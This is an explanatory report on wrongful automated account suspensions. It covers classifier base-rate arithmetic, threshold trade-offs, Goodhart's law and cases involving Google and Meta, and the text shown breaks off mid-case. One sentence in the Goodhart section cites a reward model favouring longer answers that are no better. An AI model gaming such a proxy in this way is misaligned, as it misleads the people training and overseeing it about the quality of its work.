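# Wrongful automated account suspensions, the limits of appeals, and the comparison with Goodhart's law

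## How automated suspension works and why a good classifier can still ban many innocent people

Automated account suspension uses software to find accounts that break an online service's rules and to restrict or close them, often before any person has looked. Social networks, email providers, ride-hailing companies and AI companies all do it. Meta removes millions of posts and accounts a day from Facebook and Instagram, most of them automatically, according to its *How technology detects violations* (2023). A suspension is a temporary or reversible loss of an account, a disablement is a loss that the service intends to be permanent, and "ban" covers both. Some people who lose accounts broke no rule, but how often this happens and how often appeals correct it are disputed.

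The practice spread quickly in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. In 2020, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, argued that the new automated processes should be transparent, easy to appeal and temporary. In 2026, it found that they had become permanent.

The Hansons, a couple who run a business from Portugal, are among the people disputing a ban. Meta closed the business's account, which the husband compared to someone shutting your storefront overnight. The Next Web (2026) quoted the reply they got: "All your information will be permanently deleted." They could not ask for another review.

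### From signal to appeal

*Predictive Response Optimization* (Wilson, Goh and colleagues, 2025), a paper by engineers at Meta, describes in some detail how Instagram and Facebook act against scraping, the automated copying of other users' data. Other kinds of abuse require different signals, but the steps are much the same.

An automated suspension system starts with signals, which are measurable facts about an account, such as its age, how often it sends requests, how many other accounts share its internet address, what browser it uses and what penalties it has had before. A classifier, a statistical model trained on past examples, turns these signals into a score, here between 0 and 1. The higher the score, the more the account resembles the offenders in the training data. People or software must first label those examples. *Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* (2022) describes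 a Facebook system that learns first from a large set of accounts labelled automatically by "low-precision mechanisms", and then from a better set labelled by hand.

The threshold is the score above which the system acts. For experiments in 2023, Wilson and colleagues set each classifier's threshold at 90% precision, meaning that nine in ten of the accounts above it were automated, according to human labels. Instagram's rule at the time was to disable an account temporarily (a suspension in the terms used here) if the highest score from any of several classifiers reached a threshold. Otherwise, the system did nothing.

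Over 14 days, the researchers assigned 546,289 high-scoring accounts to that rule. At exactly 90% precision, about 55,000 of them would not have belonged to bots. The real figure could be lower, since the researchers put precision above 90% and the rule's cut-off may have been stricter than the score needed to enter the experiment. Taking the highest of several classifiers' scores tends to raise the figure, because each classifier adds its own mistakes but catches many of the same bots as the others. The 55,000 figure is therefore only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

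Facebook sent most accounts that scored above the threshold through a recovery procedure for hacked accounts. It disabled an account outright if a second, general abuse score was also high, if the account was new, or if it had recently been through the recovery procedure. A person hacked twice in a short time could therefore have their account disabled. Meta (2022) describes the same two-step process for posts, in which one model predicts whether a post breaks a rule and separate enforcement software deletes it, demotes it or sends it to a human reviewer.

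Milder actions include a warning, a text-message code, a CAPTCHA (a puzzle that people find easier than bots do) and a strike, which is a recorded violation that counts towards heavier penalties later. YouTube removes a channel after three strikes in 90 days. A mistaken mild action usually does less harm, because an innocent person can type in the code and carry on. But Wilson and colleagues report that a bug in one Instagram check, which asked owners for photographs of their face, left some accounts with no way to pass. Their software, which learns from the results of past actions, stopped using that check two days after the bug was discovered.

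Notice and appeal come last. A service has a reason to keep the notice vague, because naming the signal that triggered the suspension would tell spammers what to avoid. An innocent owner then has to appeal without knowing the evidence. Meta promises in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) that people make the final decision on appeals against account disablement, while The Next Web reports that the company is giving AI more power over appeals. Both can be true if software handles the earlier rounds.

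Appeals also cost money, and Wilson and colleagues list the size of the team that processes them among the costs an anti-abuse system has to keep down. Their experiments used one signal of user complaint, the number of days on which an account filed a bug report. Fewer than three users in a thousand filed any, so complaints from wronged users were too rare for the software to learn from. The Instagram model that predicted these reports had a normalised error of 1.13, which is worse than the score of 1 for a model that always predicted zero.

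### What the service cannot see

The rules concern things that server logs don't record, such as a user's purpose. *Deep Entity Classification* (Xu, Goossen and colleagues, 2021) defines an abusive Facebook account as one created for the purpose of abuse. The Facebook system described in *Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* is meant to classify accounts as abusive before they have done anything abusive, so it can only classify them by their resemblance to accounts that offended.

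Identity is just as hard to observe. Kozlov, Yuen and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Changes to Fake Account Verification Systems*, attribute the vast majority of harmful actions and content on social networks to fake accounts, so it matters whether a real person is behind an account. But the service sees only a device, an address and some behaviour. If an account is hacked, any penalty for the thief's actions also falls on the owner.

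Harm often happens later and elsewhere, as when someone scrapes profiles today and uses them for phishing next month. Instagram therefore measured scraping harm by counting suspicious requests, weighting each by how much identifying information it returned. Even when the whole offence is on the screen, software can miss differences in meaning that people see easily. Meta's 2022 explanation shows a misleading health post next to a near-identical copy in which two changed words make the headline accurate.

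Each of these is a proxy, a measurable signal used in place of something the service cannot measure directly. Proxies are often good, but they are sometimes wrong, and on a service with a billion accounts those errors are enough to do a lot of damage.

### The arithmetic of rare offences

Four quantities describe how well such a system does. The base rate is the share of all accounts that are offenders. Recall is the share of offenders that the system catches, and those it misses are called false negatives. The false positive rate is the share of innocent accounts that the system flags, and these accounts are called false positives. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that broke a rule.

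If 1 in 10,000 accounts on a service with 1 billion accounts are offenders, the service has 100,000 offenders and 999,900,000 innocent accounts. Its classifier is good, with 95% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate, so it clears 999 of every 1,000 innocent accounts.

- It catches 95% of 100,000 offenders, which is 95,000, and misses 5,000.
- It flags 0.1% of 999,900,000 innocent accounts, which is 999,900.
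- It flags 1,094,900 accounts in all, and 95,000 ÷ 1,094,900 gives a precision of about 9%.

More than nine in ten of the flagged accounts are innocent. The innocents outnumber the offenders by 9,999 to 1 at the start, and a small fraction of an enormous group is still larger than nearly all of a tiny one. In general, with base rate b, recall r and false positive rate f:

precision = (r × b) ÷ (r × b + f × (1 − b))

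If engineers cut the false positive rate tenfold, to 0.01%, and recall stays at 95%, the system still flags 99,990 innocent accounts. Precision rises to about 49%, so about half of the flagged accounts are innocent. To reach the 90% precision of the Instagram experiments at this base rate, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one in 95,000 innocent accounts.

The base rate therefore deserves as much attention as the classifier. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that 5% of Facebook's monthly active users are abusive accounts, five hundred times the rate in the example. At that base rate, the original classifier would have a precision of 98% on a billion accounts, but it would still flag 950,000 innocent ones, almost as many as before. A system can have high precision simply because abusive accounts are common, even if it flags many innocent ones.

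The proportion of accounts that are abusive also falls as early filters remove them. Xu and colleagues report that Facebook took down 1.3 billion abusive accounts in the last quarter of 2020, most within minutes of registration. A classifier that checks the remaining accounts has fewer abusive ones to find, so at the same false positive rate, a larger share of the accounts it flags are innocent.

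Repeated testing also increases the share of innocent accounts that get flagged. A false positive rate describes a single test, but a service may run the test every day. If daily errors at a rate of 0.01% were independent, about 3.6% of innocent accounts would be flagged at least once in a year. The true figure would be lower, though still above 0.01%, because an account that looks odd one day usually looks odd the next.

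Published statistics often measure none of these things. Facebook said that of the fake accounts it blocked in the third quarter of 2019, it had acted on 99.7% before any user flagged them (Fortune, 2020). The denominator is the accounts Facebook blocked, so the figure excludes every fake account the company missed and is not recall. It also doesn't measure how many of the blocked accounts were genuine. EFF cites leaked Meta documents according to which algorithms for detecting terrorist content incorrectly deleted nonviolent Arabic-language content "77 percent of the time". This probably means that 77% of the deletions were mistaken, which is a precision of 23%. If 77% were the false positive rate, Meta would have been deleting most ordinary Arabic posts.

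### Moving the threshold

A service can reduce false positives by improving the classifier, which is slow, or by raising the threshold, which is quick. Raising the threshold lets more offenders through, and how many depends on how much the scores of innocent users and offenders overlap. The table assumes that both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, spaced so that the second row reproduces the example above.

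| False positive rate | Innocents flagged | Offenders caught | Offenders missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999,000 | 99,200 | 800 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 999,900 | 95,000 | 5,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 99,990 | 84,500 | 15,500 | 46% |
| 0.001% | 9,999 | 68,100 | 31,900 | 87% |

Moving from the second row to the third spares about 900,000 innocent people and lets about 10,500 more offenders stay, or 86 innocent people spared for each extra offender. Moving to the fourth row spares another 90,000 innocent people and lets another 16,400 offenders stay, or between five and six innocent people spared for each extra offender.

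Whether either step is worth taking depends on how many wrongful bans are as bad as one missed offender, and data can't settle that. Someone who answers "fifty" would take the first step but not the second. The number should differ between spammers and people who prey on children, and between a week-old account and one that holds ten years of family photographs or provides someone's livelihood.

Wilson and colleagues write this choice into their mathematics. For an account that may be posting spam, the quantity to minimise is

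abuse + w × cost

where abuse is the number of spam posts and cost is the number of legitimate posts blocked. The weight w is the exchange rate: blocking one legitimate post counts as much as allowing w spam posts. In a second version of the problem the system minimises spam while it keeps blocked legitimate posts under a fixed budget, and the business sets the budget. Either way a person picks a number. Part of what the number weighs is guesswork, too, because once the system disables an account it has to estimate how many legitimate posts the owner would have made.

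Companies know that they are trading one kind of error for another. Gharbaoui, a Facebook manager, told Fortune that keeping both down "is a very hard tradeoff". Sometimes companies discuss the choice publicly. Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation* quotes Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, in January 2025 on raising the threshold by requiring "much higher confidence" before the company's filters take content down.

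A system that is not yet performing as well as it can may be able to penalise fewer innocent users without missing more offenders. After signs that Instagram was penalising too many users of its mobile website, Wilson and colleagues added lost activity there to the harms the system had to limit. Activity on the mobile site rose 68% and scraping fell 12%. This comparison of one week with another had no control group, so other causes may have contributed. Still, it suggests that the earlier settings had been harming users without stopping any extra abuse.

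### Goodhart's law

This explanation assumes that nobody changes their behavior in response to the classifier. Its scores stay as informative as they were at the start, and the errors occur because the signals are imperfect and offenders are rare. Goodhart's law concerns what happens when using a measure changes it.

In the early 1970s, central banks that wanted to control inflation began to target the money supply, and each country tended to choose the measure of money that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down. *Goodhart's law* (2018), a repost of a later account by the British economist Charles Goodhart, grants that the oil shock and other upheavals would have weakened them anyway. But he found it remarkable that the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had targeted. This led him to remark, at a 1975 conference in Sydney,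 that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He intended this as a "humorous, throwaway line", and the standard reference for it is now Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell had reached a similar law by studying social programmes. He wrote in 1979 that the more a society uses a number to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more the number distorts whatever it was supposed to monitor (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, 2018). One of his examples was the share of crimes that police solve. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, apparently including some he had not committed. The best-known version comes from the anthropologist Marilyn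 Strathern's *'Improving ratings'*, a 1997 paper on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Manheim and Garrabrant split Goodhart's law into four mechanisms. They write G for the goal and M for the measure used as a proxy for it.

The regressional variant is the simplest. The measure equals the true quantity plus random noise:

M = G + noise

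Anyone who selects high values of M selects partly for high G and partly for lucky noise. Suppose G is how automated an account really is, on a scale where accounts average 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and the score adds noise that also has a standard deviation of 10. Half of the variation in scores is then real and half is noise, so the best estimate of the truth moves only half as far from the average as the score does:

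expected G = 50 + ½ × (M − 50)

An account that scores 90 has an expected true value of 70, and the other 20 points are noise. A service that bans its fastest posters therefore also bans people who were having an unusually busy day. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a work on the theory of AI agents, describes this as the easiest variant of Goodhart's law to beat and advises "just use Bayes", which here means discounting each score by its known unreliability. This is the same base-rate calculation as before, applied to a continuous score instead of the categories guilty and innocent.

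In the extremal variant, selection reaches a region where the old relationship no longer holds. Height helps in basketball, but the tallest man on record needed leg braces to walk, according to *New paper* (2018) from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Garrabrant worked out the four types. Similarly, a service that bans the accounts with the most logins from one internet address might ban students at a university. If one account in 10,000 has an extra 60 points of error on the last paragraph's scale because it shares the university's address, these students make up about 4% of the accounts that score above 90, and the average true value in that group is 71. Above a threshold of 110, they make up about 82% and the average true value falls to 60, so the stricter threshold catches a more innocent group. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi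 and Hoang (2024) prove that the effect of selecting harder depends on how the errors are distributed. When very large errors are common enough, pushing the measure further can become useless for the goal, which they call the weak form of the law, or harmful, which they call the strong form.

The causal variant arises when the people in charge act on the measure in a way that stops it from tracking the goal. If a service caps every account at 20 posts an hour, no account can post quickly, and posting speed no longer separates bots from people. Similarly, a company that counts its errors by successful appeals can lower the count by hiding the appeal form. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a related example from AI training, in which a model that has learned to associate length with quality gives higher scores to longer answers that are no better.

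In the adversarial variant, a measure fails because people adapt to it in pursuit of their own goals. Spammers work out the speed limit and post just below it, so the accounts still above it increasingly belong to fast human posters. Wilson and colleagues recorded a similar adaptation. In March and April 2023, their system began to show suspected scrapers a warning that they had to acknowledge before continuing, and it used this action 13% of the time. A month later the share had dropped to 4%, because some scrapers were resuming almost immediately after the warning appeared. Getting around a penalty is a little different from evading a detection signal, but the case shows how quickly scrapers can adapt. Their success was only partial, since overall scraping fell 24% over those weeks.

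### Ordinary error and Goodhart failure

The regressional variant may not deserve Goodhart's name. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a reply to Garrabrant's original list, objects that it does not feel like what the original law was about, and that any definition that includes it is very wide. Manheim and Garrabrant would answer that it is the most fundamental of the four variants, because no inexact measure escapes it. That is a reason to treat it separately here. A threshold is a form of selection, so on their definition every suspension system suffers from Goodhart's law, and the label doesn't help distinguish one case from another.

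The objection seems right for the purpose of understanding bans. With well-behaved noise, a stricter threshold produces a group with a higher share of guilty accounts, as the table of thresholds shows, and using the measure does not make it less accurate. The wrongful bans are ordinary classification errors, which any imperfect test produces when offenders are rare, and there can be an enormous number of them. The first example produced a million wrongful bans without any spammer adapting or any manager chasing a target, so a large number of wrongful bans is not, by itself, evidence of Goodhart's law.

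A Goodhart failure is an error that grows because someone selects or optimises on the measure. The better classifier described earlier flagged 95,000 offenders and 99,990 innocent people. If half of those offenders learn what triggers it and change their habits, its precision drops from 49% to 32%. The false positive rate stays the same, and the same innocent people lose their accounts. If the service then lowers its threshold to catch the offenders it now misses, it will flag more innocent accounts than before.

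Better signals, a higher threshold or a human check on doubtful cases will help with ordinary errors, and the benefit will last. The same fixes become less effective against a Goodhart failure as people adjust to them, so the service has to keep changing its signals or remove the incentive to game them.

A suspension system may be wrong about innocent people from the start, or it may become wrong because someone put pressure on the measure it uses. Telling these apart takes evidence over time, and Goodhart's observation about the money supply suggests what kind. He could compare the measures that central banks had targeted with the ones they had left alone during the same oil shock. A service could similarly compare error rates from before and after a signal came into use with those of signals it recorded but never acted on. This comparison also helps to rule out other causes of a signal's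 decay, such as a software bug or a change in how people use the service. Each of the cases that follow faces this test.

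## Google and the fathers who photographed their children for a doctor

In February 2021 a father in San Francisco lost his Google account after he photographed a swelling on his toddler's genitals. He took the pictures on a Friday night to track the problem. A nurse then asked for photographs for a doctor to review before a video appointment the next morning, so his wife texted some close-ups from his Android phone to her iPhone and uploaded them to the health provider's messaging system. The doctor prescribed antibiotics and the infection cleared up. But his phone had also backed up the pictures to Google's servers, and two days after he took them Google disabled his account over "harmful content" that "might be illegal". Kashmir Hill's *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor* (The New York Times, 2022) reported the case and calls him only Mark.

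Mark had once worked on a large technology company's tool for taking down videos, and he expected a human reviewer to clear the matter up. He explained the infection in his appeal, which Google rejected a few days later without giving a reason. Within a week of the photographs, San Francisco police had begun to search his data under a warrant for everything in the account, including his messages and location history.

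Mark learned of the investigation only in December 2021, when the police wrote to him. The investigator had tried to reach him earlier, but Mark's phone number and email address no longer worked. The investigator's report concluded that "no crime occurred". Mark asked him to tell Google this, but by Mark's account the investigator said there was nothing he could do. Mark then sent Google the police report with another appeal, which also failed. In about June 2022, Google told him it was permanently deleting the account. He asked a lawyer about suing and decided it was probably not worth $7,000.

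The day after Mark's troubles began, much the same thing happened to a father in Houston whom Hill calls Cassio. A paediatrician had asked him for photographs of his son's infection. His phone backed them up, and he sent them to his wife over Google's chat service. Google disabled his account while he was buying a house. That autumn, a Houston detective called him in and quickly cleared him after seeing his messages with the paediatrician. Google still kept the account closed, although it was ten years old and Cassio was a paying customer. Neither father got his account back, according to an update from Hill in Pixel Envy's *From 2022, on Google's Account Locking Practices*.

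### What the reviewers saw

Both software and human reviewers contributed to these errors. Google's procedure required a human moderator to confirm that a flagged image met the US federal definition of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) before the company reported it. Claire Lilley, Google's head of child safety operations, told The New York Times that reviewers had not detected a rash or redness in Mark's photographs. Elsewhere in his account, they also found a video from six months earlier of a young child lying in bed with an unclothed woman, which Google considered problematic. Mark did not remember the video and could no longer open it, but he guessed that he had filmed his wife and son one morning.

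Google stood by both decisions after the police cleared the men. In a statement quoted by 9to5Google, it said it follows US law in defining CSAM and that its reviewers consult paediatricians so they can recognise users seeking medical advice. Hill, who saw Mark's photographs, found the decision to flag them understandable because they were explicit pictures of a child's genitals.

The missing rash is weak evidence, though. Mark had reported swelling, and the doctor had used the same photographs to make a diagnosis. A visible rash is a proxy for a medical purpose, just as nudity is a proxy for abuse, so the reviewers were using one proxy to check another. The family's exchange with the nurse and the doctor would have settled the question, but it took place on the wife's iPhone and the health provider's system, where Google had no access to it. Mark described the exchange in his appeal, but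 Google has not explained why it didn't believe him or didn't think the exchange mattered.

### Matching known images and recognising new ones

Google looks for CSAM in two ways, and only one of them could have picked out these photographs.

The older method is hash matching. Once someone has confirmed that an image shows abuse, software computes a short code from it, called a hash, and adds the code to a list. When a user uploads a picture, the software compares its hash with the list. A cryptographic hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, so it finds only exact copies. A perceptual hash, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, changes little when someone crops or resizes the image, so it also finds altered copies. Neither kind can find a picture that nobody has listed. About 90% of the imagery that Google reports matches known material, according to *How we detect, remove and report child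 sexual abuse material* (Jasper, 2022), an article by the company's head of trust and safety.

Hash matching can go wrong if two unrelated pictures produce nearly the same code, or if the list contains a picture that doesn't belong on it. The first error is extremely rare. The European Commission's *Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2025) cites an estimate for PhotoDNA of at most one false positive in 50 billion. The same document reports that Google's reviewers rejected 18 of 1,576 items flagged by hash matching in the EU in 2023, or 1.1%, and 10 of 1,834 in 2024. These rates have different denominators. The PhotoDNA estimate is for how often the tool makes a false match at all, while Google's rate is the share of flagged items that reviewers rejected. Some of those 28 items may have been perfect matches to pictures that should never have been on a list.

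The newer method is a classifier Google developed in 2018 to find images that are not on any list. Google trained it on potentially illegal images from users' accounts and on harmless ones, so that it would not flag photos of a baby in the bath or a child running through a sprinkler. When the classifier flags a picture, a reviewer looks at it. If the reviewer confirms the flag, Google locks the account, searches it for more such images, and reports the user to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearinghouse for such reports, which can pass the case to the police.

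A classifier of this kind judges the contents of the picture, chiefly nudity and the apparent age of the person shown. Those features usually accompany abuse in the training images, but they don't make an image abusive. The law professor Kate Klonick mentioned to The New York Times the intentions of the photographer and the behaviour of those sharing the photograph, neither of which is visible in it. The same file can be a medical record in a doctor's inbox and part of an abuser's collection somewhere else. A system that judges only the file must give the same answer in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them. More training data can't remove that error, and a higher threshold might not have helped Mark either, because a close-up taken for a diagnosis resembles abuse more than a bath photograph does.

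Google's published error ratio does not cover the classifier. Yubo, a social app, told the European Commission that its moderators took no action on 20% of the cases its software had flagged as new CSAM or grooming in 2023, and 13% in 2024. The Commission also cites Thorn, which makes detection software, for a classifier that can reach 99% precision, "meaning a 0.1% false positive rate". But 99% precision doesn't imply that rate. By the base-rate formula, both figures can hold only if at least 9% of the images scanned are CSAM, whereas Microsoft identified CSAM in about one in 370,000 of the items it scanned.

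Even an accurate error ratio for Google's classifier would probably not have counted the flags against Mark and Cassio as errors. Google counts a flag as false when its reviewers reject it, and its reviewers confirmed these. A mistaken confirmation can also spread to other companies, because NCMEC adds newly found abuse images to a list it shares with them. NCMEC counted Mark's and Cassio's sons among more than 4,260 "potential new child victims" in 2021. There is no evidence that their photographs were added to the list, but Mark's wife deleted her copies in case Apple flagged her too.

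By the test for Goodhart's law, the fathers' cases look like ordinary error. Neither man had changed his behaviour because of the classifier, and nothing suggests that the signals had become less reliable because Google was using them. Lilley acknowledged that the pandemic had led more parents to photograph their children for remote appointments, which would have given the software more innocent pictures to misclassify. It would be a Goodhart failure if abusers learned to pass off their images as medical ones and Google's reviewers grew suspicious of every such explanation. That worry is plausible, but these two cases provide no evidence for or against it.

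### What the police figures measure

In 2023 and 2024, about half of the reports that NCMEC referred to Germany's federal police were criminally relevant under German law. The police received 205,728 referrals in 2024, of which 106,353, or 52%, were relevant, according to *Bundeslagebild Sexualdelikte gegen Kinder und Jugendliche 2024* (BMI, BKA and UBSKM, 2025), a joint press release by the interior ministry, the police and the federal commissioner on child abuse. For 2023, a paper from the German parliament (Bundestag, 2025) gives 89,336 relevant referrals, just under half of the 180,287 that Germany told the Commission it had received.

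Other countries publish less. Denmark received 10,918 reports in 2024 and opened 2,097 cases. Ireland gave the European Commission a count of 13,334 reports for 2024, but not the number police could act on. It also listed 73 identified children and 72 charges or summonses. Either figure divided by the number of reports would be a poor measure of accuracy, because one suspect can generate many reports and a charge may follow a report from an earlier year.

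The German figures don't establish that 48% of reports were false positives. They cover every company that reports to NCMEC and combine hash matches, classifier detections and grooming reports. The companies report under American law, and an image can meet the American definition without being criminal in Germany. Sweden gave the Commission a similar warning about Swedish figures. Google's rules also forbid things that some countries' criminal law may permit.

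Intent also matters to the police. Facebook's data scientists studied a small sample of users whom the company had flagged for sharing such images and judged that more than 75% "did not exhibit malicious intent", according to a later New York Times article reprinted in the NZ Herald. Some were teenagers in a relationship who had sent each other intimate pictures of themselves, and others had shared a crude meme because they thought it was funny. The finding concerns only the users' intent, and in many of these cases the software may have classified the image correctly.

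A flag therefore raises three separate questions: whether the image is CSAM, whether the user committed a crime, and whether the user broke the service's rules. Only the last determines whether a ban is a false positive as this report uses the term. The police cleared Mark and Cassio of any crime. Carissa Byrne Hessick, a law professor who writes about these offences, also said that medical images do not qualify as abuse material. If she is right, both bans were false positives, at least with respect to the photographs. Google has never conceded this, and nobody outside the company and the police has been able to judge the video.

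An EU law that had let companies voluntarily scan private messages has lapsed, but German police were still receiving over 10,000 referrals a month in June 2026, according to *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch* (Meister, 2026).

### Reporting a suspicion and closing an account

The case for acting on weak evidence is that a missed report can leave a child with an abuser. Google's *What is CSAM?* describes how a report about a single image led police to someone who was abusing children in their care, and three children were rescued. American law also requires Google to report the CSAM it finds. Someone who considers an innocent person's lost email a small harm compared with a child's continued abuse will want a very low threshold for acting.

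Google's example supports reporting a single reliable match, but not using a loose classifier, because the image was already known and hash matching could have found it. Another of Google's examples supports a loose classifier better. The company reported images that an account holder appeared to have made in a classroom, some of them new to Google, and police found and protected two children. Google chose these cases, so they can't show how often a doubtful flag leads to finding a child in danger.

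The stronger reply is that the law requires Google to make a report but doesn't require it to close the account permanently. Jasper treats these as separate steps. In the first half of 2022 Google made over a million reports and, "where appropriate", suspended about 270,000 accounts. One account can lead to many reports, so these figures don't mean that three-quarters of the people reported kept their accounts. Someone can accept a low threshold for telling the police and still want a much higher one for permanent deletion. The police can check a report by getting a warrant, interviewing the parents and ringing the doctor, and Cassio's detective needed only to see some messages.

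Google could have reported both men immediately, blocked them from sharing files, and kept their data until the police had finished. In the NZ Herald article, Dave Willner, who has worked on trust and safety at several technology companies, raised the concern that paedophiles collect and trade pictures that parents took innocently. This approach would have dealt with that too. Removing the picture stops that copy from spreading, and closing the parent's email account adds nothing. Waiting has a drawback, since some investigations take months and some reports are never investigated. Reporting can also do harm, since the police obtained Mark's whole digital life, and Klonick pointed out that a parent in his position might lose custody of a child. But once the police had looked at everything and cleared him, Google had much better evidence than its reviewers had started with, and it still let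 the original decision stand.

Hessick suspected that refusing service was simply easier for Google than working out which photographs of children are acceptable.

### Why one flag took everything

When Google disabled Mark's whole account, he lost his email, his contacts and the photographs of his son's first years. His mobile plan was with Google Fi, so he lost his phone number as well. Other companies sent their security codes to that number or to his Gmail address, so he could not log in to those services either. Google's *Your account is disabled* confirms that a disabled user also loses "Sign in with Google", which many other websites accept in place of a password.

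Jennifer Watkins, a medical worker in Australia, lost access to her Google account in 2023 after one of her seven-year-old twins, on a dare from a classmate, used a tablet logged into it to upload a video of his bottom to YouTube. The software flagged the video within minutes. Watkins didn't use YouTube herself, but the suspension soon cut her off from her work schedule and bank statements.

Losing the account also made the ban harder to contest, because the owner could no longer reach the messages, dates and neighbouring photographs that can show why somebody took a picture. Mark could not watch the video that Google held against him. Google warns on its help page that users may be unable to download their data after "egregious" violations, including child abuse. The notice dates from August 2021, according to Google's log of policy changes. Google has good reason to withhold the flagged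 files, because a download could return illegal images to an offender, but it is harder to see why it should also withhold an address book. The San Francisco police had kept a copy of Mark's account on a thumb drive, and one of the two fathers eventually recovered some of his data that way.

### What Google has changed

In October 2022, two months after Hill's article, Jasper promised more detailed reasons for suspensions and an appeals process that would accept documents from independent professionals and the police, the kind of evidence Mark had already sent without success.

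Early results were mixed. A mother in Colorado had lost her account after her nine-year-old uploaded a video of himself dancing naked. Google restored it after four months, and only once The New York Times had raised the case, according to the extracts in Tsai (2023), *Google Changes Appeals Process for Suspected Child Abuse Images*. Nobody told her that it was working again. Watkins, a year later, did at least learn that the reason was child exploitation. She explained in her appeal that her sons thought "butts are funny", but Google turned her down repeatedly for more than a month. Google restored her account a day after a reporter asked about her, and then accepted that nobody had uploaded the video maliciously.

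Successful appeals seem to have remained rare in the EU. Google reinstated 10 accounts after 297 appeals in 2023 (3.4%) and 19 after 216 in 2024 (8.8%). The European Commission rightly declined to draw conclusions from such numbers. The success rate would be low if Google made few mistakes, but also if its reviewers kept repeating the same ones.

By mid-2026 Google's written policy had become more flexible. The company now promises that people will review all newly identified CSAM before it acts, and reviewers may consider the surrounding content in the account. Depending on the severity of the violation, the user may get an educational warning, lose some services or lose the whole account. Watkins had wondered why she couldn't have had a warning. Google has not published how often it chooses the milder penalties, so it's hard to know whether a parent in Mark's position would now fare better.

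Since June 2023, Google has told users that it reviews at most two appeals for some violations, including child exploitation. Google's help page lists further options for people in the EU, although outside reviewers may exclude CSAM cases. Mark waited ten months to learn that the police had cleared him. A frightened parent might use both appeals in the first few weeks and have none left when the police report arrives.

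## Meta's account bans of 2025 and 2026

Meta told many of the people who lost Facebook and Instagram accounts from May 2025 onwards that they had broken its rules, often those on child sexual exploitation, but never told them which post was responsible. The two fathers who lost their Google accounts did eventually learn which photographs had led to the suspensions. Tens of thousands of people complained about Meta's bans, and more than 500 contacted the BBC, which published *Angry, confused and worried about police*.

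A 21-year-old in Texas, whom the BBC calls Lucia, lost her Instagram account for just over two weeks. She wondered whether the software had reacted to a picture of her and a friend, also 21, in bikini tops, because she thinks they look a little younger. She had also been sending videos to her younger sister. Either explanation is plausible, since a classifier has to estimate age from appearance, but nobody outside Meta can check them. Duncan Edmonstone, who has stage four lung cancer, lost his private support groups for 12 days over a supposed breach of the cybersecurity rules.

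People accused of child exploitation also fear the police. *When Meta Deletes You*, a journalist's account in the Spokesman-Recorder of his own ban, quotes a notice in which Meta said the law required it to report suspected cases to NCMEC. Google had reported the fathers to NCMEC too.

### What caused the wave of 2025

In South Korea, the complaints soon reached parliament. In June 2025, after meeting the chair of the National Assembly's communications committee, Meta admitted that its AI tools might have enforced the rules too aggressively, according to *Meta admits possible AI overreach in South Korean account bans* (Lee, 2025). A spokesperson told the Korea JoongAng Daily that people also took part in the reviews, and could not confirm whether AI had caused the bans. Meta told another lawmaker that it was gradually recovering the accounts, but the newspaper's reporter said this did not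 seem to be true of their own account. *Meta faces backlash in South Korea over mysterious account bans* (Moon, 2025) reported that Meta's Korean office acknowledged a technical error in July, but that accounts were still locked.

In a separate incident in June 2025, Meta suspended thousands of Facebook groups, including groups for parents, Pokémon players and mechanical keyboard collectors. Some had millions of members. Meta gave the same explanation as before, telling Social Media Today that a "technical error" had affected some groups and that it had resolved the problem. It did not confirm that AI was to blame. It also denied to the BBC that there was a wider problem with accounts on Facebook or Instagram, which is hard to reconcile with what it had told the Koreans.

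South Korea's communications regulator has given the most detailed explanation of the suspensions so far. In February 2026 it opened a formal investigation, after months of fact-finding that included an on-site inspection. It said Meta had strengthened its monitoring to protect young people from sexual exploitation, and in the process appeared to have suspended many ordinary users without clear justification, according to MLex's *Meta faces probe in South Korea over alleged mass Instagram-account suspensions* (2026). An official told Digital Today that the suspensions were presumably a side effect of changes to Instagram's algorithm that followed political pressure over child safety, including a US congressional hearing in January 2024. The regulator had seen documents from Meta that other outsiders had not, but the official was only presuming the cause, and the investigation had just begun.

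If the official is right, Meta accepted more false positives in order to miss fewer offenders, much like moving up the table of thresholds in the first section. That would be ordinary classification error on a larger scale. It would be closer to Goodhart's law if Meta had begun to treat the number of accounts it removed as its measure of child safety, as Campbell's police forces did with the number of crimes they solved. Meta did publicise such a number in July 2025, when it said its "aggressive action" had included removing 635,000 accounts over sexualised comments and imagery relating to children. But companies publicise many numbers that their managers don't work towards, and there is no evidence that this one was a target.

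Meta also amended its policy on child sexual exploitation three times in the weeks after 17 July 2025. It has not said whether the amendments affected any of the disputed bans, but they can't have caused those made before that date.

Nobody outside the company knows how many of the bans were wrong. Even if Meta had been right about 99% of those 635,000 accounts, it would have wrongly removed 6,350, and at 95% the number would have been 31,750. One petition had more than 40,000 signatures by September 2025, according to WKMG ClickOrlando's *Instagram blocks News 6 meteorologist from posting hurricane updates* (2025), but this is little help in estimating the number of wrongful bans, because sympathisers and offenders can sign too and many wrongly banned people never hear of the petition.

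### Ryan's two bans

In May 2025, Meta banned the Instagram account of a former London teacher, whom the BBC calls Ryan, accusing him of breaking its child exploitation rules. He spent a month appealing. The BBC understands that a human moderator reviewed the case in June and concluded that he had broken the rules. At the end of July, Meta restored the account and told him by email, "We're sorry we've got this wrong," adding that he had done nothing wrong.

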